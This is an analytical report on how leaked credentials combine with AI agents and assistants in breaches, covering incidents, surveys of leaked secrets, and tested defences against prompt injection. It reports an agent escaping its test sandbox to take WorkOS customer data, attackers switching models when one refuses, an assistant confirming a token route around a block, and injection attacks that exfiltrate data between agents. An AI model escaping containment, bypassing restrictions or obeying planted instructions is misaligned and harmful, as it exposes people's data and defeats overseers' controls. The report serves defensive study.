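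Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that more than 151,000 sign-in attempts against 327 accounts at eight organisations all failed. Almost 98% of the attempts hit accounts that were already locked. If that share holds for the whole campaign, Microsoft's systems fully checked only about 3,000 guesses, or nine per account, so guessing faster gained the group almost nothing.

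The stolen credentials worked because an application signs in without a user, a password or a second proof of identity. Using four of them, the group signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. The security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the intruders' address at almost 1,000 customer organisations, and the sign-ins succeeded at more than 300 of them. At one organisation, an application gave itself the highest administrator role. The group also added new secrets valid until 2028, so it could still have got in if a customer had cancelled only the original credential.

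Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the theft gave access to more than 2,250 customer organisations, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, summarising the same FBI alert, gives that figure as attempted sign-ins. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Microsoft's report, also counts attempts. The figure probably refers to attempts, because Huntress could confirm far fewer successful sign-ins.

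The AI may have contributed little to the part of the attack that succeeded. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list", and such a script doesn't require a language model. According to Microsoft, ARTEX sped up the group's scanning, password guessing and misuse of applications. But nobody knows how the group got the ConnectWise credentials, and without them it would have had no list of customers to sign in to.

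In some attacks, Storm-0940 gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. Help Net Security reports this right after describing the password guessing, but none of the guesses succeeded, so that must have been a separate attack.

### The FBI alert

The FBI's alert about ARTEX, issued on 13 November 2026, dates the first malicious campaigns to August and gives the same figure of under three hours for some intrusions. It also warns that people with little expertise can now run complicated attacks, and several at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, intruders took personal information about some 67,000 people. The published summaries don't explain whether those attacks began with an exposed credential, so the attacks are evidence of ARTEX's use in general, but not necessarily of its use with exposed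 credentials.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from an outside company. An intruder can therefore switch models if one refuses to use stolen credentials, as GitGuardian's did. The FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models most often on intruders' systems, because they are cheap and capable and seldom refuse.

Intruders' own agents also produce a lot of conspicuous activity. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and moves between stages of an attack faster than a person could, and by default it does nothing to hide this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly considers such frameworks conspicuous in general, but warned that later versions may be less so. An intruder who brings an agent therefore gains speed, but may be more likely to be detected than one who uses the victim's own AI assistant.

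### Google's credential harvest

Google's threat researchers describe an intruder who went from an idea to thousands of stolen credentials in less than six hours. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the intruder already had access to one organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a group of agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, collected credentials, fixed technical problems and changed network addresses to avoid blocks, without manual help. Their requests came from the first victim's legitimate addresses.

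The AI may have supplied skill as well as speed. A skilled programmer usually needs some time to write software that scans thousands of targets and handles errors, and the six hours included writing it. Someone who lacked that skill might not have managed the campaign without the AI. But Google says only that the intruder was probably after money, so outsiders can't tell whether this person could have written the software without help.

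Google also found a system for managing stolen secrets left open on a separate server. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to cloud and AI services. That total doesn't come from the six-hour campaign, and some of the secrets may have long since stopped working.

Help Net Security reports that in the same period, Google's researchers saw another group go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. The researchers still consider the current use of these tools unsophisticated, though effective.

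### Deleting a company's storage

The AI is harder to identify in an attack on a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* summarises Microsoft's investigation of the attacker, which it calls Storm-3168. The attacker controlled two non-human identities. It used one to make more than 300 successful searches of the victim's cloud account over about 15 and a half hours. It used the other to attempt more than 150 deletions and credential thefts in 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. The victim lost most of the targeted storage accounts.

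The attack's speed doesn't prove that an AI was involved. The searches came about once every three minutes, which a person could match, and the deletions came about once every four seconds, which a simple script could match. Microsoft concludes from the timing and the overlapping use of several tokens that the attack was automated. The stronger evidence that the attacker used a language model comes from the security company Sysdig, which had investigated the same attacker earlier and found written reasoning in the attacker's code.

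The attacker also tried to delete databases but failed because the interface version it used didn't support the request. If an AI was running the deletions, it didn't adapt this time, whereas the agent in the key vault case got past the same kind of error in 28 seconds.

Microsoft found that a secret for one of the two identities had appeared in a public GitHub discussion, but couldn't confirm that the attacker used it to get in. The damage depended on the second identity's roles, which allowed it to manage and delete storage. Locks on some resources blocked part of the destruction, even though the identity had permission for it.

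### Accidents without an intruder

An AI tool can expose credentials while it does what an employee asked. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two cases that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to check proposed software changes. The project's written instructions sent the assistant to a settings file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel system and a business reporting service.

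In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to the outside company that ran its language model. In a new copy of the project that lacked the file, it collected all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then warned the engineer about the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

This time the AI changed the outcome, because an engineer who opened the file by hand would have seen the same passwords but wouldn't have sent them to another company. The firm lost control over who had copies of the passwords, but NordLayer doesn't report that anyone misused them. If the settings file had contained only the one token, the ten leaks would have exposed only that token.

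In NordLayer's second case, a company had blocked its AI assistant's official connection from reading internal documentation, but employees could still create API tokens that opened the same pages. An employee asked the assistant whether a new token would offer another way in. The assistant confirmed that it did, and the restriction no longer had any effect. An intruder signed in as that employee could have bypassed it the same way.

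An AI agent breached WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, without a malicious intruder being involved. A security researcher was running tests with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated test environment, entered an internal WorkOS sales application and took customer data. WorkOS confirmed the breach on 6 November 2026 and admitted both the faults that allowed it and that it had been slow to notice. The researcher deleted the data. Nobody had aimed the agent at WorkOS, so this breach wouldn't have happened without it. WorkOS has since cut off internet access to all the tools it built for its own staff, which suggests that others could have reached the application too.

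### When saving time changes the outcome

Nobody has rerun any of these incidents without the AI, so the last column of the table is a judgement from the published accounts.

| Incident | Whose AI | What gave access | Probable result without the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Victim's | A control page with a broken sign-in | No theft, unless the page offered another way to run commands |
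| Nx | Victims' | Malware on developers' machines | A similar theft with an ordinary search program |
| Unit 42's case | Intruder's, then also the victim's | A service open to the internet | The same route, over days or weeks |
| Key vault | Intruder's | A leaked application secret | The same theft, more slowly |
| ConnectWise | Intruder's | Stolen application credentials | Much the same sign-ins, from a script |
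| Google's harvest | Intruder's | One organisation's cloud account | Uncertain, depending on the intruder's skill |
| Storm-3168 | Probably the attacker's | Two non-human identities | The same deletions, from a script |
| Coding assistant | Victim's | The engineer's own files | No leak |

Microsoft says in its annual security report that intruders' use of AI has cut parts of an attack from days to minutes without adding new methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Microsoft blames "too much standing access, too loosely enforced".

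But saving time can decide whether a theft succeeds, because the firm may cancel the credential before a slow intruder finishes. Suppose that, while a leaked credential still works, the firm has the same chance of cancelling it each hour. The table gives the chance that an intruder finishes before the firm cancels the credential, for a firm that takes a day on average and one that takes 30 days.

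| Time the intruder needs | Firm that takes one day on average | Firm that takes 30 days on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 99.6% |
| 4.5 days | 1% | 86% |

The intruder who stole data from Cloudflare through Drift took about four and a half days. An attacker working at that pace would almost always fail against the faster firm, while an agent that needed five minutes would almost always succeed. Both would usually succeed against the slower firm. The key vault agent therefore only saved time if its victim would have left the secret working for weeks, but it may have made the theft possible if someone was about to cancel the secret. Microsoft's timings don't show which happened, because they start when the agent began its search, not when the secret leaked.

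Attackers can also use the time saved on one victim to attack others. CrowdStrike reports that a group it links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator guiding the important decisions. It confirmed that the intruders got into nine of them, or at most 4.5%, and continued operating there. If the same people could have attacked only 20 organisations by hand in that time, at the same success rate, they would have got into about one. They would probably have chosen those 20 more carefully, though, so the real gain is likely to be smaller than ninefold.

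## How common the conditions are, from surveys and scans

An incident becomes public only if someone notices and reports it, so incident reports can't show how many other firms are vulnerable to similar attacks. To estimate that, researchers have counted the conditions such an attack needs: leaked credentials, AI tools with wide reach, surplus permissions and missing logs. Some scan what is visible from the internet, and others survey employees about what happens inside their firms.

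### Secrets in public code

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells scanning tools. It found 28.65 million new secrets (its word for credentials) in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 55% matched the known format of a particular service's keys. The rest only resembled credentials in how random they looked and what surrounded them, and GitGuardian's software discarded those that seemed harmless.

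Changes to that software can move the total by millions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's original figure of 23.8 million for 2024. The company has since reprocessed its old data with a better filter and now gives about 21 million for that year.

The total number of secrets rose because developers published 43% more commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025. Secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

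About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year, and if it didn't also run them on older code, some of that rise comes from wider detection. Most of these keys let a thief run AI models at the owner's expense, as happened to METR, but don't give access to anyone's mail or files. Exceptions include tokens for Coze, a platform for building agents, which often carry broad permissions over the whole account.

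GitGuardian also found a credential in 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code helped to write, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. In its monthly figures, the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it. The yearly figure of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, is higher than the highest month, which is impossible for an average, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the mismatch.

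Claude Code's commits also contained about twice as many lines as other developers' commits for much of the year, so the leak rate per line may have been no higher. Its users may differ from other developers. More than half of the people active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, and beginners may leak more keys with or without an AI. The safest conclusion is that AI-assisted commits leaked more often for part of 2025 but no longer did by the end of the year.

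Firms keep most of their secrets outside public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, though the internal figure covers only organisations that let it scan them, presumably its customers. Of the internal incidents, 28% were entirely outside code, in chat and documentation tools such as Slack and Confluence. AI assistants search this kind of material, so a key that someone pasted into a chat two years ago may appear in an answer to anyone who can read the channel.

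### How many of the secrets work

A leaked secret may no longer work because its owner cancelled it or it expired. It may also have been a placeholder, or a string that only looked like a key.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) separated working keys from other matches better than most studies. They searched the code that about 10 million websites send to visitors' browsers for keys to 14 services, then checked with each service whether the keys still worked. Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 worked, or 0.09%. Nearly all the rejects came from one loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matched tracking codes and other harmless strings. The Cloudflare pattern had the same fault. Excluding both services, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates worked, or 21%.

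GitGuardian has run similar checks on three other collections. One came from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that was hidden in ready-made code packages and collected secrets from the machines that installed them.

| Where the secrets were | Found | Worked when tested | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites, all 14 services (Demir and colleagues) | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% |
| Websites, OpenAI keys only (Demir and colleagues) | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
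| Public settings files for agents' connectors (GitGuardian) | 24,008 | 2,117 | 9% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 (GitGuardian) | 33,185 | 3,760 | 11% |
| Companies' own code servers, left open to the internet (GitGuardian) | 80,000 | 10,000 | 13% |

GitGuardian's figures for the share of leaked secrets that work are minimums, because nobody can test a password without knowing which system it opens. Even if only a tenth of the 28.65 million secrets on GitHub worked, that would be nearly 3 million.

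Leaked secrets that work tend to stay valid for a long time. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. The company sometimes shortens this to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is wrong because the calculation excludes secrets that were already invalid in 2022. On the websites that Demir and colleagues studied, working keys had been visible for a year on average. About half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers told the owners.

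A working key can also be harmless. GitGuardian's own estimate is that about 10% of working secrets open only test systems or trivial data.

### Connectors and exposed agent servers

Agents often reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 of these servers by finding candidates through search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacting each one to confirm that it was an MCP server. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 29% accepted a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth.

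The 40.55% figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave any visitor access to more than 5,000 customer and business records. It had both wide reach and no credential check. The researchers don't estimate how many others like it there are.

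*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a smaller scan, found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run were gone three days later. Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a key, as many of Zhou's did.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 88% need credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A fixed key has to be stored somewhere, and some people publish the file that holds it. This explains the 24,008 secrets GitGuardian found in connector settings. The company partly blames the official set-up guides, several of which show users how to type the key straight into that file. Among the keys that worked, the most common were for Google's services, followed by those for PostgreSQL databases, which may hold a firm's own records.

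Agents can also leak credentials through skills, add-ons that contain instructions and code for a particular job. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. Of the 17,022 skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) exposed credentials, including 83 that did so on purpose. In 107 skills, the developer had left a credential in the published files. More often, a skill printed its user's key while running, and the agent's language model read it.

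This is the only one of these scans that used a random sample from a known population, so the 3.1% can be trusted to within about a quarter of a point for that marketplace. The scan doesn't show how many people had installed the faulty skills.

Surplus permissions are harder to see from outside. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects that contained settings for AI coding agents. The settings let an agent run a broad class of commands without asking in 6.2% of the projects, and loaded a connector without fixing its version in 9.8%, so that whoever controls the connector's code could change what the agent runs. The researchers, most of them at the software company Red Hat, measured what the files declare, which a firm's other rules may override. Their scanner and the program that checked it both misread one kind of permission, and correcting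 the mistake removed 62 findings.

Whole agents are sometimes open to the internet as well. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat applications. It should accept connections only from the same machine, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 copies facing the internet, of which more than 15,000 (about 3%) had known flaws that would let an outsider run code on them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that showed visitors the agent's full settings, including API keys and OAuth secrets. A visitor to one of these pages got both the credentials and the agent. Nobody has counted how many of the copies belonged to companies.

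### What staff report about reach and logs

Scanners can't detect a firm's internal permissions or whether it keeps logs, so the main evidence on these comes from surveys. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half the respondents worked in IT or security and half in software development. 1Password, which ran the phishing test described earlier, paid for the survey and sells software for controlling agents' access.

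Of these respondents, 71% said AI agents at their company could reach sensitive data such as customer information or personnel records. Some of that access is surely appropriate, because an agent that handles holiday requests has to read personnel records. In 41% of organisations, agents reached data that nobody had approved, which is a closer measure of excess permission. Among developers, 40% gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

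Of those surveyed, 71% reported gaps in seeing which agents use which credentials, including half of those who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure". A third of the IT and security staff did not know how many agents or other non-human identities their company used. In Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 90% of respondents reported some gap in seeing how identities are used. Delinea sells software for managing access, and even an excellent security team might report some gap.

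In a Palo Alto Networks (2026) survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers, 96% thought human accounts had access far beyond what their roles required. That percentage doesn't measure how many accounts have too much access, because a respondent could give the same answer about ten accounts or ten thousand.

### Why answers about incidents are weak evidence

In 1Password's survey, 27% of respondents said their company had suffered a security incident or breach because a non-human identity had too many privileges. Among developers who use AI agents, the share was 33%.

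Neither figure is a rate of incidents caused by AI, because non-human identities also include ordinary software, such as a backup program with an administrator's password. The question set no time limit, so an incident from 2019 would count, and two respondents from the same company may have reported the same event. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports that 46% of the developers run agents in production. If the 33% covers only them, it comes from about 230 people and has a margin of error of plus or minus six points. Firms that use agents may also have more incidents because they have more software, and so more accounts.

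Survey results also depend on whether respondents know what happened and how they define an incident. A firm without logs may have had a breach that nobody noticed, which lowers the figure, while loose definitions raise it. For example, 10% of firms might have had such an incident and all reported it, while one in five of the other 90% counted a minor mishap as one. The survey would then show 10% + 18%, or 28%, almost the same as 1Password's result.

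Surveys differ on how many organisations had an "identity-related breach" in the past year. Sophos surveyed 5,000 IT and security leaders and found that 71% of organisations had one, according to Security Management (2026). ConductorOne, which sells identity management software, found 80% (Digital IT News' *ConductorOne Future of Identity Report Released* (2026)), and Palo Alto Networks found nine in ten. The Sophos and Palo Alto Networks samples are large enough that chance would account for only a point or two of the gap between them. The rest must come from whom they asked and what each meant by a breach.

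1Password also found that 47% of developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content. This figure would include both attacks and cases where an agent obeyed a harmless note in a web page.

Two well-known annual studies avoid some of these problems by interviewing firms about particular incidents, but they measure cost. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, paid the Ponemon Institute to carry out the 2026 study of insider incidents. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year as AI Creates New Blind Spots* (2026), the researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. Every organisation had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so the study can't show how common such incidents are.

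Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* gives the average yearly cost per organisation as $10.3 million for careless or mistaken staff, $4.7 million for malicious insiders and $4.5 million for credential theft. Credential theft therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the total. The interviews behind these figures ended in September 2025, before most of the incidents involving intruders' own agents.

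IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), also produced with the Ponemon Institute, puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, up 12%. IBM, which sells security products and services, also reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonations and malware made with AI. Those attacks use the intruder's AI, so the increase doesn't show how often someone misuses a victim's own assistant or agent.

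### Why the rates can't be multiplied

The published rates for these conditions can't simply be multiplied together, as the invented rates in the worked graph were, because they are based on counts of different things. GitGuardian counts secrets and commits, Zhou and colleagues count servers, Chen and colleagues count skills, and 1Password counts people. A rate of 1.5% per commit can't be turned into a rate per firm without knowing how many commits each firm publishes and how unevenly the leaks are spread across firms.

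Secrets were spread very unevenly across the one set of machines that anyone has examined. Of the 6,943 machines that Shai-Hulud 2 infected, 56% held ten secrets or fewer and 6% held more than 100. (GitGuardian's full report says that about 30% held more than ten, but the 44% in the shorter online version, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), fits the published distribution.) Multiplying averages would hide the few machines where a thief could do the most damage.

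Multiplication also assumes that the faults are independent, and the worked graph showed how much the answer changes if they aren't. Kapner and colleagues' totals allow a rough check for one pair. Of their 2,660 projects, 260 loaded a connector without a fixed version and 165 let an agent run broad commands without asking. In total, 409 projects had at least one of these faults, so 16 had both. If the faults were independent, we would expect 260 × 165 ÷ 2,660, also about 16, so this pair doesn't seem to cluster. Both faults are project settings, though, and the result may not hold for leaked credentials.

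The 1Password survey comes closest to covering all the conditions, because the same 1,000 people answered every question:

| Condition at the respondent's company | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Someone exposed, leaked or improperly shared a non-human identity's credential | 28% |
| Agents can reach sensitive data | 71% |
| Agents reach data that nobody approved | 41% |
| Staff can't fully see which agents use which credentials | 71% |

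If the four conditions were independent, about 6% of respondents would work at a company with all of them (0.28 × 0.71 × 0.41 × 0.71). The true share could be anywhere from zero to 28%, depending on how much the conditions overlap. 1Password could find it by counting the respondents who gave all four answers, but its published account doesn't include that count.

Even that count would not show how often the faults combine. A company may have leaked the key to its newsletter service and also have an agent with too much access, but the key may not help anyone reach the agent. The faults combine only if the leaked credential leads to that agent, the agent can open something valuable, and nobody is watching when it does. No published scan or survey measures how often all three are true within one organisation. To measure this, somebody would have to draw the access graph of each firm in a random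 sample and publish the totals, but firms have good reason to keep such graphs private.

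## Which defences break the path, and how they were tested

A leaked credential does harm through an AI tool only if it gives an intruder access to the tool, the tool can reach something valuable, and nobody stops the intruder in time. A firm can break this path at any of the three points without knowing how often all three conditions occur together. But most published tests use text planted by an outsider and assume that whoever is signed in is the real user. A defence can therefore score almost perfectly on these tests and still do nothing against an intruder who signs in with a stolen password.

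### Shrinking the credential

Firms often give an agent every permission its job might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that grants permissions for one task at a time. The test used 600 written tasks at an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all of them had 31 points of exposure. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions each task needed brought the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5 points.

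The drawback was that 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have had to ask for it or fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut this to 11% but granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings Noyan tried.

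The prediction also depends on the task description, and Noyan concedes that the model will grant too much access if someone tampers with that description. An intruder signed in as Ruth writes the description, so the system has to rely on the department's limit and on a separate set of rules that ban certain combinations of permissions for everyone. When Noyan tested these rules without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure left by three departments' limits, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

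Another way to limit a credential is to make it expire sooner. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, supports this with the Salesloft Drift thefts, in which the intruder used tokens issued months earlier. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. The article also cites an OWASP figure that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. But Cloudflare was still using Drift when the intruder took its token, so cancelling unused credentials would not have protected it.

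Short token lifetimes protect mainly against old copies. If a token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, an agent that needs five minutes, as in the key vault case, has about a 92% chance of finishing before the token expires. A thief who finds the same token in an old log a day later can't use it. Short lifetimes help less against an intruder inside the server that renews the tokens, because that server holds whatever it needs to renew them.

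A firm can also tie a token to one client. Under the Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard, the client creates a public key and a matching private key, which it keeps secret. The token carries a fingerprint of the public key, and the client signs each request with the private key. Someone who copies only the token can't produce the signature. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) includes DPoP in a system for controlling agents, but its tests don't measure how DPoP would affect real thefts.

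At Drift, binding would have helped only if the private keys were out of the intruder's reach, for example in hardware that never releases them. A simpler restriction by internet address would probably have stopped the export from Cloudflare, because the requests came from an address Drift doesn't use. To get around it, the intruder would have had to send the requests through Drift's servers.

Token exchange keeps the user's identity attached to an agent's request. The general standard is RFC 8693, which He and Yu base their gateway on. The gateway exchanges the caller's token for one that works only at the target system and never passes on the original, so an intruder who controls the target can't reuse Ruth's token elsewhere. The target can also check Ruth's permissions, although an intruder signed in as her will pass that check.

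Requiring an administrator to approve OAuth grants can stop a bad grant before any token is issued. An administrator at Vercel could then have refused or narrowed the employee's "Allow All" grant to Context.ai. This evidence comes from one incident, not a test. If 200 staff each request three applications a year and each review takes 15 minutes, the firm spends 150 hours a year on reviews. It could reduce this by reviewing only applications that request access to mail, files or customer records.

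### Shrinking the reach

Because Copilot draws on everything its user can open, a firm should clear up oversharing before it switches the assistant on. The best place to start is with folders that all staff can open, since an intruder can reach those through any account. Somebody then has to decide who needs each folder, which often only its owner knows. The firm can check the result by signing in to a test account with a new employee's permissions and asking the assistant about salaries, passwords and takeovers.

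Cleaning up file permissions protects against intruders who search by hand as well as those who use the assistant. The argument for it is based on how permissions work, not on a trial that compared firms before and after a clean-up. Such a trial could also show how long the benefit lasts, which is unknown because staff keep sharing new files. Firms could instead exclude certain folders from the assistant's search, which is quicker, but an intruder could still open those folders directly.

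To limit an agent to what both it and its user are allowed to access, a system has to check both sets of permissions whenever the agent fetches something. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) separates which tools a role may use from which records a tool may return. In its example, a store manager's agent may search support tickets but receives only those from the manager's own store, even though the tool could search them all.

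Roles alone are too coarse to set an agent's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a "support assistant", whose permissions should depend on the user, the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. The paper recommends combining several kinds of access control. None of the frameworks it reviewed applies capabilities of the kind Hardy wanted at every step from the user to the last agent.

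*AC4A* (2026) lets users limit an agent's access in plain language. A user can write that the agent may see July's calendar, and the system turns the sentence into a permission. The same permissions apply to agents that call services directly and agents that operate web pages. If the system blocks a request, it shows the user which permission was missing. Users have to manage overlapping permissions themselves. An intruder who controls the user's account could presumably grant the agent more access.

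The OMNI-LEAK experiment provides some evidence for the intersection rule. The rule stopped people without permission from getting the private numbers by asking for them, but it did not stop the attack that used the planted record.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent can't reveal a key it never receives. Among agents that had credentials, *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that leaks to illegitimate destinations were a consistent problem across seven models, even when the user hadn't asked the agent to sign in anywhere. Restrictive rules reduced the leaks, partly by making agents less likely to act. Explicitly checking the destination could make agents safer and help them complete legitimate tasks. But agents that avoided a phishing site rarely finished the task through a trusted one.

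The software around the model can also expose keys. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of the vulnerabilities in their study of agent skills to debugging messages, which agent frameworks pass to the model. Removing a key from the original skill often leaves it exposed in other people's copies.

One defence is to keep credentials in a vault. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a design in which the model picks a connection by name and trusted software adds the key when it sends the request. The paper reports a small test of 16 checks on one product. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the key did not appear anywhere the testers looked, including files and services that repeat back what they receive. However, an intruder who can instruct the agent can still use the connection for anything it allows.

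KedgeFlow adds a check on each action. Suppose an agent sends a request to take a test machine out of service. A controller compares the request with the firm's policy and issues a signed permission for that machine only. A gateway, which holds the real credential, checks that the request matches the permission, marks the permission as used and then acts. If planted text leads the agent to name the production database machine instead, the request does not match the permission and the gateway refuses it.

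He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. When they simulated losing a response after the action had taken place, the gateway refused to repeat the action because it had already marked the permission as used. In a test with a deliberately loose policy, KedgeFlow carried out a harmful action because the policy allowed it.

It also doesn't coordinate separate permissions. If a service needs two of its three machines, two agents could each get permission to remove a different one. Each request would look reasonable alone, but together they would bring the service down.

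These tests ran on a single computer with a simulated target, and a script took the place of the AI agent. They therefore don't show how many tasks a real agent would complete or how much slower it would be. With this design, no agent can make a protected change if the store of permissions or the credential service fails.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new token for each tool call. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text. No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. Each result comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how much the rates vary between runs.

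AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious event. After three in a row, the score is 0.27 and the system cuts the agent off. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single suspicious event would block payments. Each normal event closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them to return to 0.8. An outsider whose planted text triggered a refusal might therefore be able to interrupt a firm's payments.

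*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derived rules for systems like these from recordings of two applications doing 60 ordinary jobs each, so that people would not have to write them. One rule let an agent read only text files that matched certain patterns, between 07:33 and 20:25. The learned rules stopped 18 of 20 bad inputs and wrongly refused 8 of 80 normal jobs.

With only 20 bad inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the share the rules would stop runs from 68% to 99%. Some were easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs. The normal jobs included sending a report to a Gmail address, so the rules might well accept an intruder's Gmail address too. The method also assumes that nobody misuses the agent during the learning period. If an intruder were already active, the rules might treat the intruder's behaviour as normal.

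### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which keeps the model that plans an agent's actions away from untrusted text. If Ruth asks her agent to summarise a supplier's invoice and email the summary to her manager, the planning model receives only her request and writes a short program with those steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the invoice. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin.

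If the invoice contains an instruction to email a stranger, the program does not send the email, because it has no such step. The planted text can still change what the summary says. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that CaMeL handles this by checking the labels against a set of rules at each tool call. A rule could, for example, block a payment if the account number came from the invoice.

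*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where attacks had succeeded 36.1% and 24.6% of the time without CaMeL. The rate without CaMeL was already 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, so the benchmark can't measure how much CaMeL adds to the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt might do better against GPT-5.5.

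The attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker had planted text in the database with an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as data. But the agent in charge then included the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email.

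Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending data between agents separately from instructions, and no attack then succeeded in 949 attempts on each model. They also ran the OMNI-LEAK attack five times on agents that each used CaMeL, and it failed every time. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since some models in the original experiment leaked only once in dozens of questions. The stronger evidence is that text in the public table could no longer make the database agent query the private one, a step the attack needed.

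CaMeL's main drawback is that agents finish fewer tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared several defences on 15 freely available models, most of them small. In every defence except their own, the agent's model writes something that other software then enforces. The attack column covers 13,935 attempts per defence. Tokens in this table are the units of text that a model processes, not credentials.

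| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed | Tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
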